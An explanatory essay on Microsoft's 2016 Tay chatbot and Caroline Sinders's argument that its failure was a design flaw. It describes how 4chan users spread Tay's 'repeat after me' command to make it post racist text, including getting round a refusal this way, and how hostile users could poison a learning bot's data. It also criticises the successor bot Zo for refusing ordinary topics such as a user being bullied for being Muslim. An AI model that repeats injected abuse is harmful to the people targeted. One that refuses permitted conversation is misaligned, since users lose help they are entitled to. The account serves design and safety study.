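# Caroline Sinders's 2016 critique of Microsoft's Tay chatbot as a design failure

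## What Tay was, what went wrong, and who Caroline Sinders is

Tay was a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Microsoft gave it the persona of a young American woman and designed it to pick up language from the people who wrote to it. Within hours Tay was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it about 16 hours after launch. On 24 March the designer and researcher Caroline Sinders published an essay, "Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design", in which she traced the harm to choices that Tay's makers controlled. Microsoft blamed an attack by users. Assessing either explanation depends partly on knowing how Tay came to produce the offensive posts, which Microsoft never fully explained. Outsiders have had to piece this together from the posts, a few lines on Microsoft's website and the forums where people discussed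 what to send the bot.

### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team made Tay. Microsoft said on the bot's official website that its purpose was "research on conversational understanding" (quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay*, 2016). In *Talking to Bots* (2016), the communication scholars Neff and Nagy cite a Microsoft researcher on the project who also described Tay as "really designed to be entertainment".

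Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24, because it counted them as the heaviest users of mobile chat services, and gave the bot a persona of about the same age. Neff and Nagy give Tay's age as 18 to 24, while MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) gives it as 19. Tay wrote in slang and emojis, told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on users' selfies. Microsoft advertised it as an "AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill", so some rudeness was part of the product. People could write to it on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe.

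Microsoft built Tay from two kinds of material. The larger was a corpus (the collection of text used to build or train a language system) of anonymised public data, which the team said it had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", according to the page quoted at launch in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai*. A staff that included improvisational comedians wrote the rest. Microsoft never said which public data it had used, and New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) criticises the company for this. Nobody outside Microsoft can check how much offensive language the corpus already held at launch, which makes Tay's behaviour harder to explain.

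Tay was also meant to learn from users by changing what it posted based on the messages they sent it. Microsoft promised on the website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reported on launch day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Microsoft had built in some protections, such as prepared replies for a few sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police had put in a chokehold in 2014.

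According to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, Microsoft had already released a chatbot called XiaoIce in China in 2014, and people there took to it as a companion, some of them writing to it after a break-up or the loss of a job. Neff and Nagy report that by 2016 it had 20 million registered users, mainly on the social platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had held more than 10 billion conversations.

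Tay used XiaoIce's technology, and descriptions of XiaoIce are the closest thing to a public account of how Tay chose its words. XiaoIce stored many "conversation scenarios", which are exchanges that recur often enough for software to find them in recorded online conversations. When it received a message, it searched for similar scenarios and ranked the possible answers. XiaoIce's developers claimed that their scenarios covered 51 percent of common human conversations, and that the bot had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop" in which it could only improve.

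XiaoIce's record gave Microsoft only a weak reason for confidence. XiaoIce ran on networks that were less public than Twitter, as Neff and Nagy point out, and in a country that restricts speech more tightly. Its good behaviour there was poor evidence of what would happen when any stranger in the United States could address the bot in public.

### From launch to withdrawal

Tay sent its first message, "hellooooooo world!!!", on the morning of Wednesday 23 March. The best chronology of the following hours is on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), where Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, collected timestamps and screenshots. At 11:00 someone opened a thread about Tay on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose regulars enjoy provoking people who hold mainstream views. As Thomas reads it, they goaded the bot more or less at random for nearly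 six hours, getting little more than some laughs and showing no sign that they understood how it worked.

At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the command "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever text came next. Five minutes later another person posted instructions on /pol/, with proof that they worked.

Tay's account then posted that Hitler had been right, that feminists should burn in hell and that the Moon landings were a hoax. It also recited a white supremacist slogan at one user's request. Microsoft began deleting the worst posts, but according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), this was not enough. The company then took the bot offline. Tay's last message was "c u soon humans need sleep now".

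Microsoft apologised on 25 March. On 30 March Tay briefly came back online, which the company said was an accident during testing. It posted about smoking marijuana, got stuck sending the same line to its followers' feeds several times a second, and went offline for good. Later that year Microsoft released a successor, Zo, which shut down conversations about politics and religion.

Counts of Tay's posts range from about 93,000 (Neff and Nagy) to more than 95,000 (IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation*, 2019) and more than 96,000 (MIT Technology Review and New America). The lowest figure describes the account at the end of April, so Microsoft's deletions may explain the gap. Any of these counts works out to roughly a hundred posts a minute over 16 hours. No staff could have read that many before they went out, and Microsoft seems not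 to have tried. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures, no human had the final decision on what Tay posted.

### Two routes to an offensive post

Tay could post an offensive message because a user dictated it, or because Tay reused material from earlier conversations when answering someone else. Only the second involves learning, though people often describe both as "Twitter taught Tay to be racist". The evidence for the two also differs greatly in quality.

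Dictation is well documented. A user typed the command, Tay agreed, the user supplied the words and Tay posted them. The user could then crop a screenshot to the last line so the words looked like Tay's own. Davi Ottenheimer, a blogger who spotted the trick early, wrote in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that he had gone through tens of thousands of Tay's posts and that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the objectionable ones. The sample he made public was small and, by his own description, not random. Reporters who looked at the posts at the time were more cautious. The Verge attributed "many" of the nastiest to copying, and Business Insider "some — but not all".

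Tay's "repeat after me" command undisputedly existed and worked, but its origin is guesswork. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas proposed that Microsoft had borrowed rules from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot, and failed to remove this one. His evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The ALICE rule set he found does contain an entry for "repeat after me", but its scripted response is a refusal to play word games. The phrase that made ALICE echo a user was "repeat this". Thomas acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's code, and Microsoft did not confirm his theory.

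Reuse is harder to establish. Tay wrote some offensive posts that no user had dictated. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". It answered "It was made up" when asked whether the Holocaust had happened. Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* likewise attributed some of the most offensive posts to Tay's own text generation.

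Several writers concluded that Tay had added users' abuse to its stock of phrases and repeated it to strangers. Ftrain, a technologist's blog, described the bot as copying bits of input into a database and rearranging them. Mortensen, a bot maker outside Microsoft quoted in the AI Incident Database article, said that the system continuously took in new data, including the exact conversations people had with it. He understood the reason for this design, since Tay could not have discussed the day's news or weather from a fixed store of text. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, makes the strongest claim. The Tay entry in its *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats the dictated messages themselves as poisoned training data, which Tay then repeated unprompted to innocent users.

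That may be right, but none of these accounts links a particular post by Tay to particular messages from users. Thomas tried to find such a link. He first wrote that dictated text became reusable in later conversations, but withdrew the claim the same day because he could find no case of it. He read the Gervais reply as an ordinary blunder by a program that strings together associated words from a large corpus, which can happen without hostile users.

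A developer's boast that Tay learned from conversation does not prove that it drew on some users' racist remarks when it answered other people, although Walker (2016) took it as proof in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*. The developer had said only that Tay would get better at speaking "to you", and a bot can remember one user's habits without using them in replies to others. Microsoft declined to explain to reporters how it had written the algorithm, according to WBOI's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). The fairest reading is that users dictated a large share of the worst posts and that Tay generated some offensive replies without dictation. The public record does not show how many of those replies came from users' messages and how many from the original corpus.

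Still, a hypothetical example shows why reuse would be dangerous in a bot of this kind, though it does not describe Tay's algorithm. Suppose 1,000 ordinary users send a chatbot 5 messages each, and 50 hostile users send 200 each.

| | Users | Messages each | Total messages | Share of users | Share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 95% | 33% |
| Hostile | 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 5% | 67% |

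If the program learns equally from every message, the hostile 5% of users supply two thirds of the text it draws on. If it instead gave each person the same total weight, however much they wrote, the hostile share would stay at about 5%. An open bot without this correction therefore comes to write like its most persistent users, and people with a grudge or a joke to pursue tend to be persistent. Dictation, by contrast, takes only one user and one command.

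### Caroline Sinders

Sinders had experience with both chatbot software and online abuse when she wrote about Tay. In 2015 and 2016 she was a design researcher on IBM's Watson project, where she worked on language-processing tools for other developers to build into their products. She wrote in a talk description from the period that she had helped design systems for chatbot software. She holds a master's degree from New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program, which mixes art, design and technology. New America's article on Tay mistakenly calls her a "professor of computer science". Neither her own accounts of her career nor her published biography mentions such a post, and her work at the time was in design and user research.

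The other half was Gamergate, the harassment campaign against women and others in video games that began in 2014. It first targeted the game designer Zoë Quinn, after a former boyfriend published a long denunciation of her, and then spread to critics such as Anita Sarkeesian. Targets received rape threats and bomb threats, and some had to leave their homes. Sinders had made games for fun as a graduate student and knew some of the targets. In an interview for The Good Robot's *Gamergate, Harassment and Feminist Design with Caroline Sinders*, she describes interviewing victims, going to events and watching the harassers' forums without announcing herself. The harassers eventually found her, contacted her employer repeatedly and got a SWAT team sent to her mother's house.

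In those forums she saw coordinated abuse, meaning hostile messages or actions that several people plan together, often on one site, and carry out on another. Gamergate's supporters planned on Reddit, 4chan, 8chan and private chat channels, much of it in the open, and then went after people on Twitter. She recalls that Twitter would not accept the planning as evidence because it had happened somewhere else. A company that watched only its own site could mistake an organised campaign for unconnected rude messages.

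Tay's first day had much in common with Gamergate. People on 4chan posted instructions for using Tay's repeat command, and the results appeared on Twitter. Tay also posted abuse about Quinn and Sarkeesian, who had both been targets of Gamergate. Thomas found that Microsoft had given Tay a prepared reply about Gamergate, but Tay still posted the insult to Quinn.

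## Sinders's argument that the failure lay in the design

Tay's abuse of Quinn was one of the examples Sinders used in her essay. The account of the essay given here rests on passages that other writers quoted from it and on what Sinders said about Tay elsewhere. The longest quotation is in Ftrain's *Meet Tay*. In it Sinders tells Tay's makers that if a bot "can be taught to be racist, that's a design flaw", and "that's on you". Spelled out, her argument has four steps:

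1. Users could teach Tay to be racist.
2. Microsoft chose to build a bot that users could teach in this way.
3. Microsoft put the bot on Twitter, which had a history of harassment, especially of women.
4. So the outcome is Microsoft's to answer for.

The last step of the argument also depends on whether Microsoft could have foreseen the trouble. Sinders implies that it could when she calls the choice of Twitter "a large oversight". She does not suggest that Microsoft wanted a racist bot, nor does she excuse the users in the quoted passage.

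### Why she called the behaviour a feature

Sinders wrote that the racism and harassment were "not bugs; they are features", because they were in software that faces the public and interacts with users. Her wording echoes an old programmers' joke that a fault is "not a bug, it's a feature". A bug is behaviour the programmers did not intend, while a feature is something the product is supposed to do. Taken literally, her remark is false, because nobody at Microsoft intended Tay to insult Quinn. Sinders herself called the racism "accidental".

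The remark makes more sense as a comment on what Tay was able to do. Microsoft wanted Tay to pick up language from strangers and answer them in public. When strangers supplied abuse, Tay treated it like any other language. Fixing a faulty line of code would not have changed that, because the problem was what Microsoft had set out to build. The people Tay insulted, including Quinn, also had no way to tell whether its behaviour was intended.

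The remark applies better to what Tay learned from users than to what they dictated to it. If the "repeat after me" command was left over from borrowed code, as Thomas guessed, it was an ordinary bug rather than a feature. It would still be a design failure, since Microsoft decided which code to include and how to test it.

### What users could make Tay do

The word "taught" slightly overstates the evidence. Users dictated many of Tay's worst posts, and a program can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it. Sinders's argument still holds if "can be taught to be racist" becomes "can be made to post racism", because Microsoft controlled both whether Tay learned from users and whether it repeated what they dictated.

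Calling the bot itself racist also needs some care. New America notes that Tay had no coherent ideology. It could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and find words associated with it, but it had no understanding of the event or why it matters. In April 2016 Sinders led a discussion about Tay with three bot makers for the online magazine Autostraddle. One of them, the programmer and poet Allison Parrish, said that language does harm because of the intention behind it, and that a program has little to work with except the words on the surface. Parrish did not think this excused Microsoft. In Parrish's view, no program can be relied on to produce only harmless language, so nobody should release a bot with Tay's range and then "set it and forget it".

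The second step is hard to dispute, as Microsoft advertised learning from users as one of Tay's attractions. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), a paper that uses Tay as a case of misaligned AI, explains more exactly what was wrong with this choice. Tay learned from people who knew they could manipulate it, rather than from chat logs "in the wild". Its users also wanted different things from one another, and a few pranksters could shift the bot a long way by sending it extremely racist messages. The paper adds that users wanted entertainment while Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, but this is doubtful, since Microsoft also meant Tay to entertain.

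*Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) also treats the degree of adaptation as one of the most important decisions a chatbot's developers make. But it says that Tay could have matched XiaoIce's success only if, among other things, users had used it for its intended purpose. In Sinders's argument, Microsoft could not rely on that condition, because it could not choose how the public would behave and so had to design for how people were actually going to use Tay.

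### What Microsoft could have known in March 2016

The best-known precedent was a Coca-Cola campaign against online negativity from about a year earlier. Gayle (2015) reported in *Coca-Cola pulls ad campaign after Mein Kampf stunt* that the company launched it with a Super Bowl advertisement. When people marked a post with the hashtag #MakeItHappy, an algorithm turned its text into a cheerful picture. The media company Gawker noticed that Coca-Cola's account had published a cute animal made out of a white nationalist slogan, then built a bot that fed the campaign lines from *Mein Kampf*. Coca-Cola's account turned them into pictures until the company ended the campaign. Coca-Cola blamed Gawker and called its bot "a perfect example of the pervasive online negativity" that the campaign was meant to address.

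This closely resembles what happened with "repeat after me". A large company's Twitter account automatically published what strangers sent it, and somebody sent it Nazi text. Anyone planning a corporate Twitter bot in 2016 had good reason to know the story.

Anthony Garvan's 2014 game Bot or Not? is a closer precedent for a bot that learns from users, but it gives Sinders's case only limited support. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* describes the game, in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a program. The program reused phrases from earlier conversations. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan typed "Hi!" to it and got a racial slur in reply. He found that a handful of people had flooded it with racist messages. A small hostile group had therefore corrupted the bot through what it learned from users, which nobody has documented for Tay. But Garvan told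 this story in an essay published on 24 March 2016, the day after Tay's launch, so it shows that the danger was real but does little to show that Microsoft should have heard of it.

IBM had a related problem about five years earlier. A researcher gave its Watson system all of Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written slang definitions, and Watson began to swear in its answers. The team removed the dictionary. No hostile users were involved, and IBM found the problem in its own tests.

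Academic research supported the same conclusion. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study by De Angeli, Johnson and Coventry, which found that people tended to dominate conversational programs, be rude to them and assume they were stupid. A 2015 study found that people regularly used swear words and sexual words with chatbots. Given these findings, people were almost certain to be rude to Tay, though being rude to a bot differs from working out how to make it abuse other people.

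In February 2016, a month before Tay's release, a group of researchers and bot makers published a joint statement, Data & Society's *How to Think About Bots*. They described a bot owned by a man in Amsterdam that had assembled a death threat from semi-random text and posted it on Twitter. Its programmer then had to explain Twitter bots to the police. The group wrote that wanting room for messiness and innovation did not justify "indiscriminately releasing anything into the world".

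Ingram (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* that Quinn posted a screenshot of Tay's insult and blamed "content-neutral algorithms", which treat every message alike whatever it says. Quinn added that by 2016 any designer or engineer who was not asking "how could this be used to hurt someone" had failed. Sinders had learned to ask a similar question in graduate school. She told the Autostraddle group that her teacher Clay Shirky responded to every student proposal by asking what could possibly go wrong, and made the class list ways people could misuse it.

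Quinn's rule only obliges designers to ask the question, and a team could ask it sincerely and still miss the answer that mattered. Microsoft had prepared a reply about the death of Eric Garner, so somebody there had evidently considered at least one sensitive topic. The company's mistake may have been to focus on which subjects people would raise and think too little about how they might take control of Tay's words.

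### Twitter, Kik and GroupMe

Sinders was wrong to write that Tay talked to people "only on Twitter", as it also ran on Kik and GroupMe. According to Windows Central, Kik users opened a chat with the bot, while GroupMe users added it to a group of friends. On Twitter, anyone could address it with a public post.

Sinders's argument holds if Twitter was one of the places where Microsoft put Tay, even if it was not the only one, and if the harm depended on that choice. Both seem to be true. When someone dictates an insult to a bot in a private chat, only that person sees the bot repeat it. On Twitter, the insult appeared under the name of a Microsoft product, where strangers and the person insulted could read it. Sinders made this point in the Autostraddle discussion, saying that a bot on a website or in AOL's old instant messenger is very different from one on a platform with many people in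 the conversation, and that features such as tagging people can amplify the difference.

Her mistake also obscures a point that supports her argument. Microsoft already had two less public services where it could try Tay first. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*, the company said it also used Twitter because that seemed the best place to get many testers interacting with the bot. Twitter's large, open audience suited that purpose, but it also made Tay useful to harassers.

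Microsoft's choice of persona also affected the harm. Darius Kazemi, a bot maker who also took part in the Autostraddle discussion, takes care to make his bots seem inhuman. In an interview quoted in Rosenberg's *What does it mean to build bots ethically?* (2016), he said that he takes responsibility even when a very simple bot says something terrible, but that the words hurt the recipient less than they would coming from a humanoid robot. Microsoft instead gave Tay the face and speech of a young woman.

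### A duty of care for software that learns

Sinders's argument is about one bot on one platform, but Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) argue more generally in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that developers who let learning software interact with the public take on "an additional burden of care". They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions.

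Wolf and colleagues start from how companies release ordinary software. Its code is fixed at release, and when it fails, somebody on the team understands the code well enough to find and repair the error, so a company can reasonably let the public find some of the remaining faults. Learning software keeps changing after release, and its developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. A company that releases it is therefore running an experiment on the public. Wolf and colleagues think such an experiment needs a controlled environment and people who have agreed to take part, and they expect a university's review board would have objected to Tay.

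They conclude that learning software "always has this sort of vulnerability". Developers may be unable to predict exactly how it will misbehave, but they can predict that it may do something unexpected, and they should reduce that risk before release. Not knowing what a program will do therefore doesn't excuse its behavior. The same three academics had called such ignorance "itself an ethical lapse" in 2008, and wrote in 2011 that they would rather have artificial agents be "boringly predictable".

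This goes further than Sinders. Her quoted argument relies on Twitter's record of harassment, whereas theirs would apply to a learning bot on a platform with no such record. They call for new law and for review boards that would examine any learning software before its public release, which would take part of the release decision away from the company. They also want developers to disclose what they do not know about their systems, and to test and filter them more heavily than ordinary software. They object to Tay's profile as an implicit deception because the picture of a young white woman accompanied every post, while users had to make an effort to find the text saying that Tay was a bot.

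The principle fits Tay less well than Wolf and colleagues suppose. The "repeat after me" command did not depend on learning, and a tester who tried it once could have seen the problem. Sinders's simpler criticism, that Tay was badly designed, covers that mistake without adding a special duty for learning software. Wolf and colleagues are also too optimistic about supervision. They write that human monitoring on the first day would have kept all the offensive behaviour from the public. That could work only if somebody approved each post before it appeared, and Tay posted so often that Microsoft would have had to slow it down drastically. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted by Ingram, thought this would have been worthwhile for the first few days.

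### Hindsight, probing and the value of open learning

Sinders wrote after the event, when the outcome looked obvious. Ben Brown, who ran a bot start-up and was critical of Tay's design, guessed that the talented people at Microsoft would never have imagined "in a million years" that users would train Tay to say such things. The precedents are open to a similar doubt, because people collected many of them after Tay failed and looked for cases that resembled it. Microsoft could have pointed to XiaoIce, which had millions of users, or to Olivia Taters, an earlier Twitter bot that talked like a teenage girl and, in Ftrain's opinion, did it better than Tay.

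Brown's guess does not fit Microsoft's own account. ShortList's *What Microsoft's AI Twitter experiment tells us about the future of AI* quotes Peter Lee, the Microsoft vice-president who wrote the company's apology, as saying that it "had prepared for many types of abuses" but had made a critical oversight about this one. Hindsight is therefore a fair reply to the claim that Microsoft should have predicted this exact attack, but a poor reply to the claim that it should have expected hostile users to look for ways to control what Tay posted. That had already happened to Coca-Cola, and the damage to be avoided was large compared with the burden of a more cautious launch.

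Another defence is that people always test the limits of a new system, and that their tests are useful. The first claim supports Sinders's argument, because designers should plan for such testing if it is normal. Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student case study, explains that users like to "kick the tires" of AI systems, and links to her essay for the claim that the outcome was foreseeable.

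The second half is stronger. MIT Technology Review wrote that the behaviour "should surprise nobody at Microsoft", but also that Tay could help the company teach AI to recognise trolling and racism. A commenter on the Harvard case study agreed that would-be saboteurs supply valuable information, but asked whether Microsoft could have collected it through conversations that were not posted publicly. It seems it could have, because hostile messages are equally informative whether or not the bot's replies are public.

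Sinders objected that the research defence put the research above the interaction. She preferred Kazemi's suggestion that Tay should have told people how it had learned to say each thing. She thought this would have made the research more interesting and let users take part in it. Thrice Dotted, the third bot maker in the discussion, called the defence lazy, since nobody needed a bot to find out that there is a lot of hate speech on the internet.

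The hardest objection to answer is that a bot that learns less is less valuable. People talk about politics, religion and the news, and a bot that avoids these subjects will be dull. The Harvard case study made this point about Zo, the more guarded bot that followed Tay: users who expect boring answers on a subject will stop raising it, and the bot will then never learn to discuss it. Wolf and colleagues largely accept this loss. They recommend the approach of Candid, a social network whose software learned to score users' posts and held back the worst, but published nothing of its own. But software that only scores posts gets no practice at conversation.

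Sinders's position is less restrictive. She told the Autostraddle group that people could use "dangerous" or very emotionally charged data if they thought about how to shape it and present it to others. On this view, Microsoft could have let Tay read almost anything, as long as it controlled what Tay said in public. Tay would still have had less to learn from, because a bot that tries out fewer replies in public gets fewer reactions. It is unknown how much Microsoft would have lost, because it never published what Tay learned from its day on Twitter.

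## What Sinders recommended and how far it would have helped

The passages other writers quoted from Sinders's essay explain what was wrong with Tay but give no advice on building a better bot. Her advice comes mostly from a roundtable she led in April 2016 with Darius Kazemi, Allison Parrish and Thrice Dotted, which Autostraddle published, and from a later talk, *Designing for Transparency in ML and AI*. She gave the talk after January 2018, since it discusses that month's false missile alert in Hawaii. The talk does not mention Tay, so applying its advice to Tay takes some inference.

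### Word filters and prepared replies

A word filter is a list of words or strings that a bot must not use or must answer with a prepared reply. Sinders's essay evidently touched on prepared replies, because New America cites it as a source on Tay's prepared replies about Eric Garner's death. But the strongest demand for filters came from other people, in Sarah Jeong's article "How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist", which Motherboard published on 25 March 2016.

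Jeong interviewed several well-known makers of Twitter bots, including Kazemi and Thrice Dotted. According to Boing Boing, they were shocked that Microsoft had neglected precautions that bot makers considered basic. In a passage Rosenberg quotes, Thrice Dotted said Microsoft had put in "absolutely no safeguards". Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, similarly complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016) that the company seemed to have made no effort to prepare replies to particular words or topics.

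This was too strong. Tay had the Garner replies, and sources at Microsoft said it had some filters for vulgarity, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. A fairer complaint is that the safeguards were patchy, since someone had planned for questions about Garner but apparently not for ones about the Holocaust.

Microsoft could have started from a free tool. In *New npm package for bot-makers*, Kazemi (2013) released the filter he used for his own bots. The software checks each draft post against a list of strings, and the bot discards the post if it contains any of them. Kazemi's rule of thumb was that his bots should say nothing he wouldn't say himself, so the list covers racist, sexist and ableist terms but leaves out ordinary swear words. The filter also matches parts of words, because people keep coining new compounds. It therefore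 blocks "homogenous" and "Pakistan", which Kazemi accepted in order to miss fewer slurs.

How much a filter would have stopped depends on what is on its list and whether it checks the bot's posts or the users' messages. The table below applies some simple lists to four of Tay's posts, assuming that the list of charged subjects includes Hitler, the Holocaust and rape.

| Tay's post | List of slurs, checked against Tay's posts | List of charged subjects, checked against Tay's posts | List of charged subjects, checked against users' messages |
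|---|---|---|---|
| "It was made up", when asked whether the Holocaust happened | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The reply that Ricky Gervais learned totalitarianism from Hitler | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| "taylor swift rapes us daily", to a journalist who had mentioned the singer's music | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The word "swag" written on a picture of Hitler | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A list of slurs would have caught none of these, though it would have stopped other posts in which Tay used slurs for Black people. Checking both users' messages and Tay's replies for charged subjects would have caught three of the four. According to MIT Technology Review, Azeem Azhar proposed roughly this the day after the launch. He said Tay should have refused words like "Holocaust" and "genocide" or answered that it knew nothing about them. The check would have missed the picture because a list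 of words can't recognise a face. The picture came from a game in which Tay circled a face in a user's photograph and wrote a message over it.

Azhar also thought Microsoft should have stopped Tay from repeating what people sent it. This matters more for the dictated posts than any blocklist. BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark. When Tay declined to comment, the user got round the refusal with "repeat after me".

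Coded language is harder to filter. In her talk, Sinders tested the best-known white supremacist slogan on Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a text is. The tool did not rate the slogan as especially toxic, because none of the words is openly racist or violent. Tay recited a slogan of this kind for one user. Rob Dubbin, who made the Twitter bot Olivia Taters, had similar trouble with random text. He told Jeong that after he added a filter, the bot would produce something offensive that got past it.

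In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) object to what word filters block by mistake. O'Hara worked at Microsoft's research division. The three researchers found that bot developers still treated the filter as the default safeguard in 2017. A bot that cannot say "Pakistan" cannot talk about the country or with people whose families come from there. Racist talk is only a small part of talk about race, which also includes history, music and what parents tell their children about being a person of colour in America. The researchers add that some Black speakers have reclaimed a word that others use as a slur, and a word list cannot distinguish the two uses.

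Microsoft's next English-language bot, Zo, shows how this worked in practice. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes more than a year of conversations with it. When the writer told Zo "I get bullied sometimes", it replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added "for being Muslim", it said it had no interest in chatting about religion. Zo dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but chatted about going to church, and if a user persisted with a forbidden subject, it left the conversation. Microsoft said it was using "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation".

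Zo could still be offensive. In a 2017 conversation about healthcare, it called the Qur'an "very violent", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. Microsoft said it had corrected the fault. Researchers were still studying the same two kinds of error in 2025, when *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* audited the automatic moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. It tested how far the tool relied on explicit slurs and how it treated educational material about marginalised groups.

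Kazemi's filter suited his bots better than it would have suited Tay. A joke bot can discard a joke and write another without anyone noticing, but when a chatbot refuses to answer, the user sees the refusal and may take it as an insult. Tay still needed a filter, because a day of dull evasions would have done much less harm than what it posted. But a filter was a poor long-term solution for a bot that Microsoft wanted people to befriend.

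### Designing for the setting

In the roundtable, Sinders observed that tagging people can amplify a bot's effects, but she did not turn this into a rule. Parrish agreed and thought that the bad words in Tay's output mattered less than how Tay displayed them. Parrish compared this to software by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that scores selfies. Parrish said it would be fun to play with in an academic setting, but "seems awful" when somebody offers it to the public as a judgement of their attractiveness.

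Dubbin's bot, Olivia Taters, replied only to people who followed it and had therefore agreed to hear from a bot. With the same restriction, Tay could not have sent unwanted replies to strangers. The restriction would not have protected Zoë Quinn, because a hostile follower could still have got Tay to post a public insult about her. To prevent that, Microsoft would have needed a second rule against tagging or naming private individuals who had not written to Tay. The ban on tagging would be easy to enforce, since Twitter marks every username with the same symbol and software can find it without understanding the sentence, but names in ordinary text are harder to catch.

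Dubbin could also watch his bot and delete bad posts by hand. He was astonished that anyone would let a bot post "ten thousand times an hour" and expect not to regret it, though Tay's actual average was nearer 6,000.

Microsoft changed the setting after Tay. Entrepreneur reports that it kept Zo within Kik, a messaging app with a much smaller audience, although by 2018 Zo was on Twitter too. The smaller audience reduced the harm a bot could do to bystanders, which was the most distinctive part of Tay's failure, but it didn't protect the person talking to the bot. The Quartz article describes a hypothetical girl who confides in Zo that she is being bullied for wearing a hijab. Zo's reply would hurt her even in a private conversation.

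### Knowing the corpus

Sinders told the roundtable that developers often leave out where a corpus came from and how people created it. Her example was Reddit, whose data anyone could download. Its boards range from extremely racist ones to ones about makeup, and a bot trained on all of them will cover that range unless its makers plan for it. Reddit's rules and the way it enforces them also shape what people write there. She compared leaving out this context to treating data from Fitbit activity trackers as a measure of health when it only measures activity.

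Of her recommendations, only this one could have prevented the blunders that users hadn't dictated to Tay. If the reply about Gervais came from associations in the original corpus, as Russell Thomas thought, then removing a command or blocking hostile users would not have stopped it. Fortune (2022) reported an extreme example of how strongly training data can affect replies. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained a language model on millions of 4chan posts, and when one user prompted it with a harmless tweet, it replied with a racial slur.

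Some bot makers abandoned a corpus after reading it. Higgins (2016), in *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*, recalls planning a bot built from popular songs of around 1900 that the New York Public Library had digitised. He dropped the idea after finding that much of the sheet music was extremely racist.

The usual way of testing a language system will not reveal such a problem. Developers train the system on part of the corpus and measure how well it predicts the rest. Thrice Dotted pointed out that if three quarters of the people in a collection of news articles are men, the same is true of the articles held back for the test. A system that has learned to predict mostly men will therefore score well.

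A bot can also produce offensive text from respectable sources. Kazemi's bot Two Headlines took a headline from Google News and replaced its subject with the subject of another. Professional news sites don't print slurs, so he thought he hardly needed a filter. But the bot produced lines such as "Bruce Willis looks stunning in her red carpet dress". Some followers found these especially funny, but Kazemi saw a joke at the expense of transgender people. He added software that estimates the likely gender of a first name, and had the bot discard any swap between a man and a woman. The original headlines were harmless, so he could only have found the problem by looking at the bot's output.

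Schlesinger and colleagues say Tay's main database kept growing as users' conversations were added to it. The public evidence doesn't establish that, but if they are right, a careful study of the corpus on Wednesday morning would have been out of date by the evening. Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, has a safeguard against this. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that a bot can remember details within one conversation, but that a human supervisor must approve anything it retains for everyone. Kunze said people had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku and had failed. This is a company's account of its own product, but the mechanism is simple enough to be believable. It would have stopped Tay from reusing abuse in later conversations, but users could still have dictated offensive messages for Tay to repeat.

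In a later talk, Sinders extended the idea from developers to the public. She wanted every data set to have a rating, and products to have something like an ingredients list showing what data went into them and who made the algorithm. She divided transparency into "legibility" (people can understand what they are shown), "auditability" (they understand it well enough to notice and report a fault), and agency (they can get something changed). She was disappointed with Perspective partly because she could find nowhere to submit her own research on neo-Nazi language.

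New America likewise wanted Microsoft to open Tay's training data to outsiders, but warned that people might be able to identify individuals in it. Sinders had faced this problem when she studied harassment for the Wikimedia Foundation, which expected her to share her research openly. Her team reported how many people it had surveyed and when, but withheld anything that could expose a victim. Microsoft could have described Tay's corpus similarly without releasing any messages.

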